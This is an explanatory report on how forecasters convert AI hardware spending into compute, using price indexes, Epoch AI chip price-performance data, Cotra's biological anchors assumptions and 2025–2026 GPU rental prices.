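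The date when spending reaches a given share of GDP depends on whether US or world GDP is the denominator. The four companies build data centres and sell services in many countries, and world GDP is about four times US GDP. As a share of world GDP, their spending would reach any given ceiling about two and a half years later (ln 4 ÷ ln 1.74). The level of the ceiling is a judgement about investors and governments and cannot be determined from price data.

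A ceiling on spending's share of GDP would also slow the growth of compute, because once the share stops rising, spending grows only as fast as nominal GDP. If nominal GDP grew 6% a year and price-performance still improved 45% a year, compute purchases would grow about 1.5x a year (1.06 × 1.45), compared with around 3.5x at present rates.

### Official indexes for computers and chips

BLS and BEA also publish price indexes for computers, semiconductors and software. Dividing hardware spending by a computer price index should give a quantity of computing, but whether it does depends on how the statisticians adjust for quality.

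A matched-model index follows the price of the same model from one period to the next. It captures improvements in quality if sellers cut the price of an old model when a better one arrives. Suppose a chip costs $10,000, and a year later the maker launches one that is twice as fast at the same price, without cutting the price of the old chip. A matched-model index shows no change, although anyone who buys the new chip pays half as much per unit of speed.

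A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price depends on quality. In its simplest form:

**ln(price) = constant + β × ln(performance) + year effect**

The change in the year effect is the change in price with performance held fixed. For the two chips' launch prices, the index falls 50% if β is 1, meaning that price rises in proportion to speed. If β is 0.5, a chip twice as fast is worth only 41% more, and the index falls 29%.

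*How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2018) shows how much the two methods can differ, using Intel's desktop processors from 2000 to 2013. Between 2009 and 2013, the paper's preferred hedonic index fell 42% a year, while the matched-model index in the PPI fell 6% a year. Over those four years, the hedonic index fell 89% in total and the PPI index fell 22%. A constant budget would have bought about nine times as much processing power by the end of the period according to the hedonic index, and 1.3 times as much according to the PPI.

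The cause was a change in Intel's price lists. Intel cut the price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within four quarters of launch, but only about 20% of those it introduced after 2009. Byrne and colleagues could not tell whether Intel had really stopped discounting older chips or had stopped publishing the prices its customers paid. Either way, the matched-model method missed most of the improvement. (Up to 2004 the official index had fallen even faster than the hedonic ones.)

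Their choice of quality measure also mattered. When they controlled for technical features such as clock speed, the hedonic index fell more slowly after 2004, much as the official one did. Clock speeds had stopped rising, but Intel was still improving performance in other ways, such as by putting several processors on one chip. Scores on standard computing tasks captured those gains. AI chips pose a similar problem, because their peak speed and speed on real work can grow at different rates.

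Matched-model indexes can also mislead for AI chips. Epoch AI uses a price of $30,000 for Nvidia's H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of about 7% a year. By the end of 2025 most spending had moved to newer chips, and the GB300 offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. An index that tracked only the H100 would have missed that gain.

### The computer index in 2025 and 2026

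BEA's price index for private investment in computers and related equipment fell about 21% a year between 1995 and 2000, from 1,065 to 317, in FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index*, which sets 2017 at 100. Between 2010 and 2025 it fell only 4% in total, from 108 to 104. It rose 1.9% between 2023 and 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the performance bought by an average dollar of AI chip spending more than doubled. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, the index rose 5%, according to FRED.

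Deflating by this index therefore lowers the measured growth of hardware investment. According to FRED, nominal US investment in computers was 73.3% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and FRED's *Real gross private domestic investment* gives 65.4% after BEA's price adjustment. But if all the money had been spent on AI chips whose price-performance grew 45% a year, the quantity of computing would have risen about 150% (1.733 × 1.45 = 2.51).

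Some of the difference reflects real price increases, because BEA's category includes laptops, printers and ordinary office machines, many of which became more expensive. JPMorgan economists estimated that some memory chips would cost up to 400% more at the end of 2026 than in 2024 (Rugaber 2026, *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat*). Apple raised laptop and iPad prices by 15–25%. Measurement error probably also explains part of the difference. Sichel and his co-authors suspected that the official computer indexes had problems like those of the chip index, and asked why computers were not getting cheaper as quickly as processors (Newswise, *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*).

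Broader price indexes are no better for AI work. BEA's price index for information processing equipment, which covers communications and other devices as well as computers, rose at an annual rate of 7.6% in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Gross Private Domestic Investment*. The index that combines this equipment with software fell 0.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED. Consumer prices for software and accessories rose 17% in the year to June 2026, according to Schwab's *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns*. These series cover different goods and buyers, and none measures the price of a calculation.

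### How statisticians price research

Most companies do research for their own use, so it has no market price. BEA has counted research and development as investment since 2013 and values most of it at the cost of doing it. A price index for research therefore has to be based on the prices of its inputs, such as salaries, materials and equipment. Companies also write much of their own software, which is hard to price for the same reasons.

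Statisticians can also subtract an allowance for rising productivity. If input prices rise 4% and they assume that researchers get 1% more done with the same inputs, they record a 3% rise in the price of research. This adjustment suits national accounts, which aim to measure what research produces. A forecaster who wants to estimate the return to research needs an index of input prices alone, weighted for an AI laboratory's mix of spending on computing and pay.

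### Mixing nominal and real series

The commonest error in this step is to combine a nominal series with a real one. Suppose spending on AI chips grows 2.44x in a year in nominal dollars, while price-performance improves at Epoch AI's rates of 45% (nominal) and 49% (real). With general inflation of 3%, real spending grows 2.44 ÷ 1.03, or 2.37x. There are four ways to combine these figures, and two of them are wrong:

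| | Price-performance up 45% (nominal dollars) | Price-performance up 49% (constant dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending up 2.44x (nominal) | 3.54x compute | 3.64x, too high |
| Spending up 2.37x (real) | 3.44x, too low | 3.53x compute |

The consistent pairs agree, apart from rounding, because removing inflation divides spending growth by 1.03 and multiplies growth in performance per dollar by 1.03, so the two adjustments cancel. A mixed pair makes only one adjustment, so it is off by the rate of inflation. This mistake is easy to make because company accounts report nominal dollars, while Epoch AI's headline figure of 49% is adjusted for inflation.

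A 3% error in one year's growth is harmless, but such errors compound over several years. Epoch AI found that the GB300 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's 2016 P100, measured in 2025 dollars. Consumer prices rose by about a third between 2016 and 2025, so the gain in nominal dollars is about 28 times. If a laboratory's nominal chip budget grew tenfold over those years, it could buy about 280 times as much peak performance. Using the inflation-adjusted figure of 37 would incorrectly give 370 times.

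The base year also matters for levels. Our World in Data gives performance per 2024 dollar and Epoch AI per 2025 dollar. Growth rates are the same in either, but dividing a budget in 2024 dollars by a price in 2025 dollars, or the reverse, shifts the result by almost 3%.

The same mistake matters more where growth is slow, as it is for salaries. Suppose a research payroll rises 20% and pay per researcher rises 10%, both in nominal dollars, while general prices rise 4%. Headcount has grown 9% (1.20 ÷ 1.10). A forecaster who deflates the nominal payroll by real pay growth of 5.8% would wrongly conclude that headcount grew 13%.

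## Converting spending into computing power with chip purchase prices

No official index tracks the price of a calculation, so forecasters build their own from the prices of AI chips. For each period, they multiply spending by price-performance, the peak computing speed that one dollar of chips buys. If a dollar buys 2.5 times as much speed as before, multiplying by 2.5 is the same as dividing by a price index of 0.4.

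### From a list of chips to performance per dollar

A forecaster lists the chips sold in a period, with the price, the peak speed and the number of units sold for each. Dividing the combined speed of all the units by the money spent on them gives price-performance. Epoch AI did this for 24 kinds of chip in each quarter from 2023 to 2025:

**performance per dollar = Σ (TPP of chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × units sold)**

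Total Processing Performance (TPP) is a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. AI chips work on numbers of 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and halving their length usually doubles a chip's speed. For example, a chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations or 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has the same TPP in both formats, 16,000 trillion bit-operations per second. US export controls also use TPP. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that when a chip's TPP differs between formats, the rules apply to the highest value.

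Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025 illustrate this conversion. They give performance per dollar relative to Nvidia's H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. Trainium2 is an Amazon chip, and TPU v6e is a Google chip.

| Chip | Spending ($ billion) | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Performance bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.3 |
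| Nvidia GB300 | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.6 |
| Trainium2 | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.9 |
| TPU v6e | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.6 |
| Other | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.8 |
| Total | 60.12 | 2.32 | 139.8 |

The $60 billion bought as much peak performance as $140 billion of H100s, or about 5.4 million chips. Dividing the second total by the first gives the average of 2.32. An unweighted average of the six ratios would be 2.96, because it would give the TPU v6e, which accounts for under 3% of spending, the same weight as the GB300, which accounts for 53%.

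In absolute terms, 2.32 is about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. Dividing by 16 gives nearly 9 × 10^10 FLOP per second at 16 bits. There are 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, so a dollar of chips could do at most 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP in a year of continuous use. The actual total is lower because chips sit idle some of the time and run below peak speed the rest.

Some forecasters simplify the conversion by using a single chip. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from a chip that does 10^15 FLOP per second and costs about $40,000, which gives 0.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar per year, rounded to 10^18. According to Epoch AI's data, the average dollar spent on chips in early 2025, when GATE came out, bought nearly twice as much computing power as the rounded figure.

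### Growth comes in spurts

Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, from 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. It fitted an exponential trend to the twelve quarters and estimated growth of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), or 45% a year in nominal dollars.

A rate of 49% a year is about 10% a quarter, but growth wasn't close to that in any quarter. Based on the spending and performance figures, growth was at most about 6% a quarter up to the third quarter of 2024, 16–25% a quarter for the next four quarters, and 2–3% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes the same pattern as growth of 6% a year until mid-2024, followed by roughly a doubling each year.

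Average computing power per dollar improves quickly only while buyers are switching to a new generation of chips, because Nvidia, which receives most of the spending, sells chips in generations and prices change slowly within each one. The H100's price, for example, fell about 7% a year. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for none of the spending in the third quarter of 2024, 20% in the fourth, 60% by the second quarter of 2025 and 79% by the end of that year. Once most buyers had switched, the average had little room to rise until the next generation arrived.

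The real path was probably a little smoother than this. Epoch AI gives each chip one price for the whole period, except the H100 and H200, which share a price, so the data omit any discounts on other chips as they aged.

A smooth trend is therefore inaccurate for individual years. Chips bought in 2024 delivered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more than those bought in 2024. A forecaster who assumed 49% growth in both years would estimate 21% too much compute from 2024 spending. For 2025 alone, the same assumption would put performance per dollar, relative to 2024, 22% too low. The errors nearly cancel over the two years, because 49% annual growth implies a 2.22-fold improvement and the actual improvement was 2.35-fold.

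The error can be larger if the forecaster extrapolates from an actual price. Starting from the first quarter of 2023 and adding 49% a year overstates computing power per dollar in the third quarter of 2024 by about 60%. Each $10 billion spent in that quarter would appear to buy as much computing power as $16 billion actually did. Using the quarterly figures for the past, and the trend only for spans that cover at least one full chip generation, is safer. Projecting 2025's rate into 2026 makes sense only if another generation is shipping in large volumes by then.

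### Number formats

The choice of number format affects the growth rate more than almost any other choice. Nvidia's best-known claim about its own progress is a gain of about 1,000 times in eight years. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the company compared the P100 of 2016, which does 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, which does 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The B200 figure also assumes sparsity, meaning that half of the data are zeros, which the chip can skip.

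Correcting for the shorter numbers divides the gain by four, and dropping the sparsity assumption halves it again. That leaves a gain of about 130 times, or 84% a year instead of 138%. Part of the remaining gain reflects higher chip prices, because the comparison uses speed per chip and ignores cost.

Among studies that do count cost, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the performance per dollar of Nvidia's data-centre chips rose 41% a year at 16 bits and 31% a year at 32 bits between 2007 and 2025, in nominal dollars. Over ten years, these rates compound to 31-fold and 15-fold gains. The 32-bit figures are a poor guide to AI because laboratories mostly train models with shorter numbers. Our World in Data's widely used series still uses 32-bit performance, though according to its notes real performance may be higher. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*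 (2023), hardware support for shorter formats raised price-performance by up to a factor of ten on top of the ordinary trend.

That gain cannot continue indefinitely, because numbers cannot get much shorter than 4 bits. TPP excludes it by multiplying speed by bit width, but this works only if speed doubles whenever bit width halves. The B300, the chip in Nvidia's GB300 systems, does not fit this pattern. Del Sozzo and colleagues give its speed as 14,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 4,500 trillion at 8 bits, so its TPP is 56,000 trillion at 4 bits and 36,000 trillion at 8 bits.

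Epoch AI's estimate that the GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 matches only the chip's 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, the gain would be about 120 times. If a laboratory cannot use 4-bit numbers, the published figures overstate how much computing power its money buys. Rescoring the GB300 at 8 bits lowers the fitted growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year and the improvement between 2024 and 2025 from 91% to about 66%. At 8 bits, the GB300 is also worse value than the older GB200.

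Forecasters also need to decide where to count the gain from using shorter numbers. Suppose a laboratory switches its training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and gets twice as many operations from the same machines. Its physical compute doubles if measured in FLOP but stays the same if measured in bit-operations, in which case the gain appears in algorithmic efficiency. Either unit is fine as long as the estimate of algorithmic efficiency uses the same one. Combining a FLOP-based compute series with a bit-based efficiency estimate would count the gain twice.

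### Which chips, at which prices

At the end of 2025, the TPU v6e was the best value on Epoch AI's list, with about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average purchase. The average is the right measure for converting spending because it reflects what buyers bought, while the best-value chip shows what a buyer with unlimited access could have had. The most powerful chip is usually not the best value. Among Nvidia's data-centre chips, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that launch prices rose 23% a year for each year's top performer, compared with 15% for the whole range. Performance per dollar improved two to three percentage points a year more slowly for the top performers than for the whole range.

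The average also depends on whose purchases it covers. Epoch AI's data include the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China and that an American laboratory would not have bought. In 2024 the H20 made up about 10% of spending and delivered roughly a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Excluding the H20 raises the 2024 improvement from 23% to about 33%. Leaving it out also lowers the 2025 improvement from 91% to about 82%, because H20 sales had nearly stopped by the end of 2025.

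Chip prices are less certain than chip speeds. Nvidia usually publishes no official price for its data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues dropped about a third of the chips from their per-dollar analysis because they could not find prices for them. Epoch AI picks one representative price for each chip, based on reported transactions, statements by executives and the value of large orders.

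Small buyers pay more for chips. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of how universities can train models on limited budgets, reports September 2024 quotes of $30,000 for an H100 and $19,000 for an A100, the H100's predecessor. Epoch AI's 2024 price for the H100 was only $2,000 lower, but the A100 quote was about 50% above the price implied by Epoch AI's data. A constant markup affects how much compute a budget buys but not the growth rate of compute. If discounts grow or shrink over time, as they may when chips are scarce, the growth rate changes too.

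Google and Amazon did not sell their chips to outside customers during the period, so the chips have no market price. Epoch AI instead uses what the companies paid their manufacturing partners. That price leaves out the profit a chip designer would normally charge, which is one reason the Google and Amazon chips in the table look like good value. It is the correct price for converting Google's or Amazon's own spending, but not the spending of a laboratory that rents those chips, because the cloud provider adds its own margin.

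Doubling the price of Trainium2 and the TPU v6e would lower average performance per dollar for the last quarter of 2025 by only 5%. Price assumptions matter more at the start of the series, when other chips, including several generations of TPU, made up almost a third of spending. Performance per dollar rose about 2.8-fold over the period for Nvidia's A100, H100, GB200 and GB300 alone, compared with 2.5-fold for all chips. Forecasts for a lab that relies on Nvidia should use the 2.8-fold figure.

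### Servers, buildings and memory

Epoch AI's prices cover only the chip and the card or module that holds it. A working cluster also needs the rest of the server, networking, a building and electricity. Under Cottier and colleagues' markups, the server and networking roughly double the cost of a chip in large clusters. For a single eight-chip machine, *$100K or 100 Days* priced all the parts other than the chips at $10,673, about 4% of the cost of eight H100s.

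The spending figure and the price it is divided by have to cover the same things. If $50 billion of capital spending is split in Alphabet's proportions, $32.5 billion goes on servers and networking. Dividing that by 2.02 (the two markups, 1.64 × 1.23) leaves about $16 billion for the chips, so applying the chip price to all $50 billion would overstate the computing power about threefold. Growth rates are safer, because the error cancels out if chips stay at the same share of spending. But the share can change. If a company builds its data centres a year before it fills them, the estimate of the compute it bought will be far too high in the first year and too low in the second.

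Peak speed is also an upper limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia's published figures assume a clock speed that a chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. Memory is a bigger concern for long-run trends. A chip has to fetch the numbers it calculates with from memory, and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch them, has improved much more slowly than its computing speed. Between 2007 and 2025, bandwidth per dollar rose about 8% a year, while 16-bit speed per dollar rose 41% a year. Over a decade, those rates produce a 2-fold gain in bandwidth per dollar and a 31-fold gain in speed per dollar.

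How much this matters depends on the workload. A program might spend half its time calculating and half waiting for data, with no overlap. After three years of progress at those rates, a dollar buys 2.8 times the speed and 1.25 times the bandwidth. The program's running time falls to 0.5 ÷ 2.8 + 0.5 ÷ 1.25, or 58% of what it was. A dollar therefore does 1.7 times as much work, an improvement of 20% a year instead of 41%. Engineers can offset some of the gap by rewriting software to move less data, which is also a form of algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI does not correct for the bandwidth gap, nor do most other studies of chip prices, because no single benchmark covers all the chips over the whole period.

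### How earlier trends compare

Estimates of growth in price-performance have risen over the past decade. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found that the price-performance of the cheapest hardware in 2017 was improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years, measured at 32 bits, compared with every four years over the previous quarter century. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, collected data on 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021 and found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. It improved faster for the 26 models that machine-learning researchers typically used and more slowly for the 57 most powerful ones.

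| Study | Chips | Number format | Growth per dollar per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Cheapest hardware, to 2017 | 32-bit | 15–26% |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | All 470 GPUs | 32-bit | 33% |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 26 used in machine learning | 32-bit | 40% |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 57 most powerful | 32-bit | 26% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% |
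| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% |
| Epoch AI | Average purchase, 2023–2025 | Adjusted for bit width | 45% (nominal) |

The evidence that hardware progress has accelerated is weak. Most of the rise in the table comes from a move to measures that suit AI better. Epoch AI's data also cover only three years, from when the H100 was taking over to just after buyers had switched to Blackwell, so they include one full jump between chip generations and little of the plateau that follows. Its interval of 36% to 66% includes the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found over 18 years. The longer record is the better starting point for a decade-long forecast.

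### Cotra's price assumption and what happened

The most influential use of a price-performance trend in AI forecasting is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which estimated when the compute needed to train a "transformative" AI system would become affordable. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and that this amount would double every 2.5 years (32% a year) before levelling off at 10^24.

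The essay series *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises how Cotra's report justified its rate. Over about 20 years, Cotra expected a factor of 3 from better transistors and a factor of 6 from designing chips specifically for deep learning. Three further factors of 2 would come from economies of scale and from chip makers spreading their research costs over longer production runs. Together, these multiply to 144. Part of the factor of 6 came from a switch to 8-bit numbers, a gain that TPP is designed to exclude. On a like-for-like basis, the gap between the assumed 32% a year and Epoch AI's 49% is therefore somewhat larger.

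The bigger error was in the starting price. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the corrections that Cotra published in 2022. The original estimate used Nvidia's V100, but the A100, released months later, gave two to three times as much performance per dollar. It assumed a rental price of about $1 an hour, when large companies were paying a half to a third of that. It also assumed that chips run at a third of their peak performance, but laboratories had since reached about half. Together these corrections multiply computing power per dollar by 6 to 14, and Cotra raised the 2025 figure 9.5-fold, to 3.8 × 10^18.

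Epoch AI's data provide a rough check: the average dollar spent on chips in 2025 bought about 8 × 10^10 FLOP per second at 16 bits. If a chip runs for four years at half its peak speed, and the server and network double its cost, each dollar spent on hardware yields 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP, not counting electricity and buildings. Cotra used 2020 dollars, and consumer prices have risen by about a quarter since then, so the figure in 2020 dollars is about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. That is nearly eight times the 2020 assumption and about four fifths of the corrected one.

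A 9.5-fold error in the starting price equals about eight years of progress at the assumed rate. Assuming 32% annual growth instead of 49% for five years understates the final figure only 1.8-fold. The choice of chip, the price paid and the share of peak speed mattered more here than the growth rate, which forecasters tend to argue about.

The same problem affected the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which 169 forecasters answered questions about global risks. Hadshar converts the median forecast of its skilled generalist forecasters to 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2024, doubling only every 4.1 years. This differs from Cotra's corrected figure partly because the question asked for the retail price at release, not the price that large companies pay. But one team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia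 article for their baseline. Their forecasts for 2024 implied less computation per dollar than chips already on sale provided. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the best hardware had passed both the tournament's forecast for 2024 and Cotra's corrected forecast for 2025.

Cotra was still fairly close on the rate of improvement. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that the report's assumptions about spending and hardware prices held up well. It attributes the report's overly long timeline mainly to algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30% a year and which turned out to be about 200%.

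## Converting spending into computing power with rental prices

Dividing spending by purchase prices gives the computing capacity a company adds in a year, but its research uses all its machines, including those bought earlier. The price to use for a year of research is therefore the rental price of compute, which is the price of using one chip for one hour. The CPI treats housing similarly, tracking rents, including an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, rather than house prices.

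When a laboratory rents its chips, a forecaster can convert its spending into computing power just by dividing the bill by the hourly rent. A laboratory that owns its chips pays no rent, so the forecaster has to estimate what each hour costs the owner.

### What an hour costs the owner

Economists call this the user cost:

**user cost per hour = (purchase price × (interest rate + expected yearly loss of value) + yearly running costs) ÷ hours used per year**

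Interest belongs in the formula even if the company paid cash, because the money could have earned a return elsewhere.

The example here is Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and is still widely rented. According to *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a price survey by the GPU rental company Spheron, a single card without a server cost $25,000–35,000 in July. The calculation below uses $30,000 and doubles it to cover the server and networking, in line with Cottier and colleagues' markups for large clusters. It assumes 10% interest, running costs of $3,000 a year (electricity, cooling, space and staff), and a machine that works 80% of the time, or 7,008 hours a year. It also assumes that the hardware loses 28% of its value each year, the same rate used for the amortized training costs.

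| Yearly cost of one H100 with its share of the cluster | |
|---|---|
| Interest (10% of $60,000) | $6,000 |
| Loss of value (28% of $60,000) | $16,800 |
| Running costs | $3,000 |
| Total | $25,800 |
| Per hour used | $3.68 |

The hourly cost depends on how much the machine is used. A machine that ran all the time would cost $2.95 per hour of use, and one that ran half the time would cost $5.89.

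The user cost is also sensitive to how fast chips lose value, which people in the industry dispute. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, contrasts the six years over which cloud companies write off their chips with the three years that sceptics expect and the seven to nine years that the hardware physically lasts. Chips rarely fail, and operators of one university supercomputer replaced only 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s per year. Most of the loss in value comes from better chips arriving, so it depends on the market. The H100's user cost is $2.71 an hour if it loses a sixth of its purchase price each year and $4.14 if it loses a third.

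### When rents and purchase prices diverge

In a calm market, rents stay near the user cost. If they rise well above it, companies buy more chips to rent out, and the extra supply pushes rents down again. During a shortage, rents can stay above the user cost for a year or more, because it takes time to make the chips and build the data centres. Purchase prices may barely reflect the shortage if the chip maker keeps its prices steady and lets customers wait.

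Machines can then gain value. If the $60,000 H100 machine is worth 10% more at the end of the year, the gain cancels the interest. The owner's cost falls to the running costs, $0.43 an hour, while renters pay more per hour that year.

The 43 cents is a poor measure of the cost of research. The formula uses the expected loss, and the owner did not expect the gain when planning the year's work. The laboratory could also have rented its chips to someone else, so each hour it spent on its own experiments cost it the market rent.

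The gap between market rent and user cost can be wide for newer chips. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $37,000 for the GB200, which uses the same processor as Nvidia's B200. Doubling that for the cluster, raising running costs to $5,000 and keeping the other assumptions gives a user cost of about $4.70 an hour. The market rent in early December 2026 was $8.92, according to figures from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, cited in 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). The report estimates that cloud companies recover the cost of a chip in about nine months. If they charged only the user cost, it would take more than two and a half years.

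### The 2026 rise in rents

Rents mostly fell until 2026. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that Silicon Data's rental index for the H100 fell 23%, from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. Crosley's headline figure is a 64% drop, but it starts from a peak price of $8, far above the index.

The reversal began over the following winter. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, put the price of one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a 38% increase. SemiAnalysis attributed the rise to demand for Anthropic's models and for open models, and to newly funded AI companies looking for chips.

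Sternstein (2026), in *Charts of the Week*, showed that by late October every Nvidia chip Ornn tracked, including the A100 from 2020, cost more to rent than in January. Rents were 9% to 143% higher than if they had fallen in a straight line over six years from launch. Sternstein writes for a venture capital firm, but concedes that the A100 and H100 had rented below that line for most of their lives and that the surge began in April.

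Ornn's H100 rate rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September, as companies that could not get enough of the newer chips turned to the H100, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Ten days later Nebius, a cloud company specialising in AI chip rental, announced price increases of 17–21% from 1 October. 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, a Chinese technology news item, gives the old and new rates. The table compares them with Ornn's September figures and the market rents for 28 November in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

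| Chip | Ornn, 7 September | Nebius, until 30 September | Nebius, from 1 October | Market rent, 28 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | $3.85 | $4.50 | $2.95 |
| H200 | $4.56 | $4.50 | $5.40 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $6.75 | $7.15 | $8.50 | $9.52 |
| B300 | – | $7.85 | $9.50 | $10.85 |

The H100's September jump did not last, which is unsurprising given that its rate had moved between the middle of the $2 range and more than $3 within 30 days. Prices for the newer chips kept rising. Nebius had also raised its prices earlier in the year. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, calculated that its October rates were 53% above the May price of $2.95 for the H100 and 56% above the May price of $6.10 for the B300.

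The table also shows that renters pay for more than peak speed. The H200 matches the H100 in calculations per second but has more and faster memory, and in late November it rented for 2.3 times as much. The B200 has about 2.5 times the H100's peak performance. It cost 2.1 times as much to rent in September, making each calculation about 18% cheaper than on the H100, but 3.2 times as much in November, making each calculation about 29% more expensive. The September and November prices may come from different indexes, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Still, the usual assumption that a new generation lowers the price of a calculation did not hold for renters in November.

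Older chips may be keeping their value because of demand for running open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that this demand extends the chips' useful life. Ornn earns money from the rental market, but its argument fits the rise in A100 rents.

In late November there were signs that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Parekh's (2026) *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* reported that SpaceX, which rents out chips from its data centres around Memphis, had cut its rate for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11, and that Anthropic had returned chips. It also suggested that new US limits on renting chips to Chinese companies could free up more chips. The indexes had barely moved by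 early December. 中财网 reported a small one-time dip in prices for chips rented without a contract, while Ornn's B200 rate was still 40% higher than three months earlier.

Because rental prices changed this much within a year, a forecaster should divide a year's spending by that year's average rental price, not the December price.

### What the indexes measure

Rental indexes can give different prices for the same chip at the same time. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two of them. An index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds (younger cloud companies, such as Nebius, that specialise in AI chips) stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, while the median advertised rate for that week was $3.53. Spending of $1 billion converts to 365 million chip-hours at the first price and 283 million at the second.

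The transaction index gives more weight to larger rentals and reduces the influence of extreme prices. The median advertised price came from 36 rates at 34 providers, so a tiny provider counted about as much as a large one. EconoTimes warns that the two figures use different data and time windows, so the 29% gap between them does not precisely measure discounts.

A transaction index is better for converting a bill into hours because it records what customers paid. Advertised rates are useful for estimating what a new customer without a contract would pay, but in a shortage nobody may be able to rent at those rates. SemiAnalysis found that capacity for rent without a contract had sold out by March 2026. Advertised rates can also lag behind the market. Nebius's October prices were well above the late-November market rent for the H100 and below it for the B200.

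Changes in the sample can also distort an index. Suppose two providers charge $4 and $3 an hour, and a third enters at $2. The average falls from $3.50 to $3.00, although neither of the first two has changed its price. SemiAnalysis designs its indexes to resist such jumps. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes them as weighted averages of prices from large clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces, combined with its analysts' surveys of contract prices. A composite like this gives a stable reference level, but it matches neither the price of renting today nor the price of a particular contract.

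Token prices are a poor substitute for any of these indexes. AI companies charge for their models by the token, a unit of text roughly the length of a short word. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that token prices and GPU rents had moved in opposite directions during the year. Token prices fall when better software produces more text per chip-hour, so using them as a deflator would count algorithmic efficiency as compute.

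The last step converts rental hours into calculations. The H100 does about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16 bits. At $2.74 an hour, a dollar rents it for 22 minutes, which gives 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP at peak speed and about 6.6 × 10^17 at half of peak. The rough calculation from 2025 purchase prices, also at half of peak, gave 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, nearly four times as many. The average chip sold in 2025 offered about twice the H100's performance per dollar, which accounts for half of the difference on a log scale. The rest is interest, electricity, buildings, idle time and the cloud company's margin. Applying a purchase-price conversion to a cloud bill would therefore overstate the compute nearly fourfold, even if the growth rate is right.

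### Spot rents and contract rents

Most indexes in the news track spot rents, the price of renting a chip now without a long commitment. Large laboratories mostly reserve capacity for a year or more at an agreed rate, so their costs change only when they sign a new contract. Nebius's price increases applied to hourly rentals without a commitment, so they affected a smaller part of its business than the headlines suggested, as Scott notes.

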